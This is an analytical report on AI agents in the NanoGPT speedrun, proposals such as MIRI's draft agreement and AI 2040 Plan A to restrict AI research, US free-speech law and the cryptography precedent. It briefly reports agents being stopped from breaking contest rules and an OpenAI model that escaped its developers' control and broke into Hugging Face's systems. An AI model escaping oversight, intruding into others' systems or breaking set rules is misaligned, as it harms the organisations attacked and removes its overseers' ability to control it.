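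Agents do better when a program can score each attempt. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested only whether agents could reproduce 19 earlier records from the NanoGPT contest, but in May 2026 agents set new records. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power. It let two agents work for about two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. The human record for reaching the target was 2,990 training steps, and the better agent needed 2,930.

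That 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Even at $3 an hour, the price of the older H100, renting the chips would have cost $42,000. Prime Intellect used otherwise idle machines. Its staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules. Agents ran a very large search with little human labour, but an individual would have struggled to pay for the computing.

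Laboratories can use the same agents with far more chips. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the claim does not appear in the model's 81-page technical report. If the claim is true, agents may increase what one person can do without bringing that person closer to the frontier.

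To set their records, the agents also relied on methods that human contestants had recently posted, including several variants of Muon. One agent found an important variant only because a restart by the staff made it download the latest public entries. In one round, Prime Intellect required the agents to propose new ideas instead of combining known ones, and neither agent could improve on the starting point.

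## Proposals to restrict AI research by law, 2023–2026

A laboratory that keeps a method secret restricts only its own staff. Anyone else who discovers the method can use, sell or publish it. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1, but this mattered less after four months because DeepSeek was free to describe how it had trained R1. A law against publishing such research would also have applied to any student or hobbyist who worked out something similar alone, and to DeepSeek if China had adopted it.

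Since 1946, the US Atomic Energy Act has restricted information about making nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even when a private citizen works it out independently. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control want similar rules for part of AI research, while others with the same fear want laboratories to publish more.

### MIRI's draft agreement

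Early proposals would have limited computing power but not restricted ideas. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set compute threshold.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed restricting research as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a pact under which the United States and China would lead other countries in halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The halt could last for decades. The draft sets these limits on training and hardware:

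- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² operations must first hand over the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must both approve the run in writing. It may use only techniques on an official whitelist.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep them in a monitored facility.

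Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 10²² operations partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A small firm that wanted to cross it could do so fairly easily by renting a machine with eight H100s for about five weeks, at a cost of roughly $21,000. The table applies the draft to projects of the sizes that small developers have attempted or might want to attempt.

| Activity | Operations | Treatment under the draft |
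|---|---|---|
| Training nanochat | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | Free |
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers | About 2 × 10²¹ | Free |
| Training GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7 × 10²² | Two governments' approval, whitelisted methods only |
| Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Publishing a far cheaper way to train general models | Any | Forbidden if officials class the research as prohibited |
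| Research on a tool for drug discovery or medical diagnosis | Any | Permitted, though large training runs still need approval or an exemption |

The draft's eighth article, which contains the rule on publishing, would restrict research that could greatly improve general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to build it. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways of spreading training across many places so that inspectors can't see it. A new international office would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one. Countries would have to stop people from doing prohibited research or helping others with it, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

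It is unclear which past contributions by small developers the article would have covered. Muon made a record-holding training run 1.35 times as fast, which is not a dramatic reduction in training time. But according to the commentary printed with the draft, the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which would include Muon. An earlier version, *Article VIII*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. It restricts any training method optimised for consumer hardware, so it would have covered QLoRA, the technique for fine-tuning a large model on one graphics card. The November text is narrower and would probably allow QLoRA.

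Later documents have not settled which research should be banned. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated that research limits must accompany compute limits, because better algorithms and hardware make a dangerous model easier to train. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a June paper on how countries could check that others are complying, deliberately leaves open which research to ban, so a hobbyist reading these proposals would learn more about how violations might be detected than about what would be prohibited.

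Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a hobbyist who stumbled on a prohibited method would be expected to report it through a secure channel and keep quiet. Each country would set penalties severe enough to deter people. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people matter most to frontier development. They also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. This group, which included the pseudonymous users who extended LLaMA's context, is too large for inspectors to interview. Scher and colleagues would rely more on social pressure there, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

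The agreement would also affect small developers indirectly. They could keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded since, as Scher and colleagues accept, nobody can recall them. But Moonshot, Meta and the other companies that supply such models could no longer train replacements at their recent scale, and the ban on better AI chips would remove one of the reasons computing gets cheaper.

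### Plan A would publish the methods and guard the weights

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published the proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Like MIRI's draft, it depends on an agreement between the United States and China, but it recommends nearly the opposite policy on publishing research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that AI projects should "basically publish everything about how they train AI models".

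The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the proposal, would have companies train frontier models only in special research data centres, which both governments would monitor. The weights, some of the data and a few settings would stay inside. The public could request the rest, including code and experimental results. Anyone could buy computing time in these centres, run experiments on partly trained models and watch a training run, with the same access as a company's own researchers.

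To make weights harder to steal, the centres would send out only about one megabyte of information a second. People would bid for shares of that capacity, and a copy of whatever they took out would go into a free public database. At that speed, a thief could still take the compressed weights of Meta's Muse Spark, about 440 gigabytes, in five days. But the thief would have to outbid everyone else for all that time and leave a public copy of the transfer.

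Under Plan A, the two governments would also limit how fast companies improve their algorithms. The authors favour tradable permits for some of their other limits, but in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* they concede that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to arrange in that way. They want these limits because they doubt that anyone can keep an algorithm secret. They made very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

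| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure site but can go home | 47% |
| Researchers stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside | 14% |

The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of better datasets, which would stay inside. The second is high because researchers can remember an algorithm and take it elsewhere. Both figures are guesses by people who say they are not security experts, but the guesses are consistent with earlier leaks and departures.

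Plan A would roughly reverse small developers' situation in 2026, when they could download strong models but learned little about how companies had trained them. They would learn the training methods but lose access to new frontier weights. Someone who wants to run a model privately or adapt it on a home computer could be worse off. A researcher with a good idea and a small budget would benefit, because they could test the idea on a frontier model for the first time. How much small developers gained overall would depend heavily on the price of computing time in the research centres, where hobbyists would be bidding against companies.

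### Licences for open models

American legislators have also proposed restricting the release of models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay opposing such rules, reports that members of Congress from both parties have repeatedly introduced proposals that would let developers release a frontier model openly only if it had a low-risk licence. According to the essay, these proposals would make it a crime to upload or even download an unlicensed model.

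Under such a law, a hobbyist could still write about training methods but could commit an offence by downloading an unlicensed model. A small firm that built its product on an open-weight model would need to know that the model was licensed, and might have to switch models if a foreign developer never applied for a licence. Several states have tried a less direct approach, making developers liable when other people misuse or modify their models. Many of these rules exempt models that were cheap to train. This helps small developers who train their own models, but those who rely on much larger models from Meta or Alibaba could still lose out if those companies stop sharing them for fear of lawsuits.

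### The case for restricting research

Supporters of a research ban begin with arithmetic. A model's ability depends on both the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the method, so a limit on compute alone would hold only until methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

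At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years. By MIRI's estimate of the chips' speed, anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without telling the authorities. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold until they were inspecting ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

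A sudden discovery would be worse, because there would be no time to adjust. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Limits on training would not prevent such discoveries, since the original Transformer experiments used, by Barnett's estimate, only 1/250 of the compute that would require approval. A ban can't exempt small developers if experiments that use so little compute can make the limits ineffective.

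The strongest objection to *AI 2040 Plan A* comes from a commenter who argues that researchers who can communicate freely might find and publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on large computing clusters no longer prevent superhuman AI. *AI 2040 Plan A* responds that companies would have less reason to look for such an algorithm if their competitors could see it immediately. That may be true of companies, but it wouldn't discourage academics or hobbyists, who often publish for the credit.

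The estimate of a threefold improvement each year may be too high for small training runs. For a run of roughly 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At that pace, the hundredfold fall would take about six years. Governments would have more time, but a halt intended to last for decades would still have to account for continued improvement.

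Supporters also argue that secrecy can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. Their best example is in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study whose second author also worked on MIRI's draft. Around 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. They had asked the right question and had the skill to answer it, so a published paper might have been enough to correct their mistake.

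Reasoning models are a more recent example, since small teams could have afforded an experiment like TinyZero before DeepSeek published its method. An agreement that covered China would also bar companies like DeepSeek from publishing their methods, so small teams might wait much longer than the four months they waited for DeepSeek's. The benefit of the delay would depend on whether researchers used it to make AI safer.

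### Howard and AI Frontiers against restriction

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that the attempt to make AI safe by controlling its development could create a more serious danger. He was responding to a white paper on licensing frontier models, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. His argument runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm.
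2. A regulator who demands such a guarantee will therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a restricted service.
3. People with the full model can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build better ones, so they will pull further ahead of people who have only the service.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, a few companies will then hold more power than governments. Others will try to join them by spending about $100 million on a model of their own, or by bribery and theft.

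Howard also thought limits on compute could not work, because gamers own a great deal of computing power and could pool it over the internet, as volunteers had done for scientific projects. He wanted governments to regulate uses of AI, such as connecting it to medical equipment or a chemical laboratory, rather than the development of models. In his view, developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

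MIRI's draft avoids part of Howard's criticism. He objected to a system that would let licensed companies keep building better models while shutting everyone else out, but the draft would stop the companies too. Scher and colleagues use the same worry about power to argue against his position, saying that a handful of people could end up controlling the first superintelligence if development continues. They would also ban research on how to train a model across pooled home computers, because they take that possibility seriously.

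But a halt would not affect everyone equally. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Their owners could keep selling access, but no newcomer could train a model of the same size, so start-ups would be permanently behind, much as Howard feared. Plan A handles this better because other companies could read the leaders' methods and catch up, although the public would still lack the weights.

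Howard's distinction between development and use has become harder to maintain. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems after escaping its developers' control. Howard could reply that OpenAI was using the model by running it, so a rule about use would apply. But a law limited to products sold to the public would not have covered the attack.

AI Frontiers makes a more limited case, that models should be open by default and restricted only where there is good evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The essay acknowledges that people can misuse open models more easily than closed ones. But it argues that if the best models were always closed, workers and small businesses would have to rent essential tools from a few large companies. It cites more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama as evidence of what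 people do when they have access to a model's weights.

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues made a related argument in *Science*, summarised in Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security*. For many kinds of misuse, they found little evidence that open models add to the risk already posed by closed models and search engines. For instance, fraudulent emails mostly fail because of protections in browsers and email services, however well a model writes them. They did not claim that open models were harmless, and they accepted that closed ones were better in some areas.

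Some of this evidence is out of date. AI Frontiers wrote in an August 2025 essay that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Since then, Britain's AI Security Institute has measured large jumps in models' hacking ability, and an open-weight model has turned newly published browser fixes into working attacks. By the essay's own standard, these findings are a reason to consider restricting models that are good at hacking, but they are much weaker evidence for banning papers about efficient training.

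MIRI argues against waiting for evidence, because the first clear proof of danger might be a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt, and say that many experts put the risk at around that level. Whether readers accept heavy burdens on small developers will probably depend on whether they find that figure plausible or consider it a guess. Evidence about hobbyists and start-ups shows that the burdens would be real, but it can't settle that disagreement.

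### The US First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging freedom of speech, which could stop an American law restricting AI research from taking effect. Mark and Scher conclude that the amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers discuss and teach algorithms, and write them in text that other people can read. Nobody uses billions of weights to express an idea to another person, so a court would probably treat weights as instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, so both conclusions are predictions.

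A system for classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. To win such a case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher doubt that warnings about future AI would meet this standard, since nobody has yet demonstrated damage on that scale.

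The government did persuade a court in 1979, when a district judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so higher courts never decided whether the judge had been right. The case also shows a practical limit of such orders, which can become useless if another publisher releases similar information.

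A licence for releasing models would have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher expect judges to accept one if it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and requires the government to justify each refusal. They think courts have usually upheld software rules that were about what the software does rather than what it expresses.

If they are right, the restriction easiest to defend in an American court would also badly hurt many small developers. A hobbyist could probably post a new algorithm, especially in an academic setting, where protection for speech is strongest, but might have no right to download the weights needed to try it. Both authors favour restricting dangerous AI, so their doubts about classifying research carry more weight than an opponent's would.

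### What happened with cryptography

Governments have tried before to control mathematical research that anyone could do with little equipment. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key encryption removed that need. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had the basic idea by 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997.

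In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea after discovering it independently. Their method for agreeing on a key takes only a few steps:

1. Alice and Bob openly choose a prime number p and a smaller number g, for example 17 and 3.
2. Alice picks a secret number, 5. She divides 3⁵ by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 5.
3. Bob picks a secret number, 7. He divides 3⁷ by 17 and sends Alice the remainder, which is 11.
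4. Alice raises Bob's 11 to the power of her secret 5, and Bob raises Alice's 5 to the power of his secret 7. After dividing by 17, both get a remainder of 10.

The number 10 is now their shared key, although neither of them ever sent it. An eavesdropper who sees 17, 3, 5 and 11 has to work out a secret exponent, which is easy here but impractical when p has hundreds of digits.

Like a laboratory's secrecy, GCHQ's bound its own staff. It lasted two to six years, depending on which discovery one counts from. Diffie and Hellman did not need a leak or a large budget. An American born-secret rule for cryptography could have forbidden them to publish, but no such law stopped them.

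The United States did restrict cryptography through its export rules, which treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to send it abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper about it. He sued the government, complaining that he was not free to teach the algorithm, present it at conferences or discuss it online. MIRI's draft would forbid much the same activities for prohibited AI research.

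In 1996 a district court agreed with Bernstein that his source code was speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. They base their view of model weights on that distinction. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its restrictions on ordinary encryption software.

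The export rules had some effect while they lasted. American companies sold weaker encryption abroad for years, even though stronger methods were in published papers. But in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program for free, and it soon spread abroad. Activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. The rules slowed companies with products to sell much more than they slowed the spread of knowledge, and a similar law on AI would probably also be hardest on small companies that try to obey it.

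The comparison between encryption and AI fails mainly because AI needs far more compute. Anyone with a personal computer could make full use of a published encryption method, but a person who reads how DeepSeek made R1 still needs a base model that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Few companies make the necessary chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so governments could limit who trains the largest models without restricting publication, an option they did not have with encryption.

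The need for compute also makes some AI methods harder for outsiders to rediscover. Diffie and Hellman could check their idea on paper, but small developers can't test a method that helps only in very large models. A ban would therefore be most effective for such methods. It would be least effective for work like llama.cpp or bloc97's three-line change. Anyone who already has a model can copy such work and use it the same day, much as people can with encryption code.
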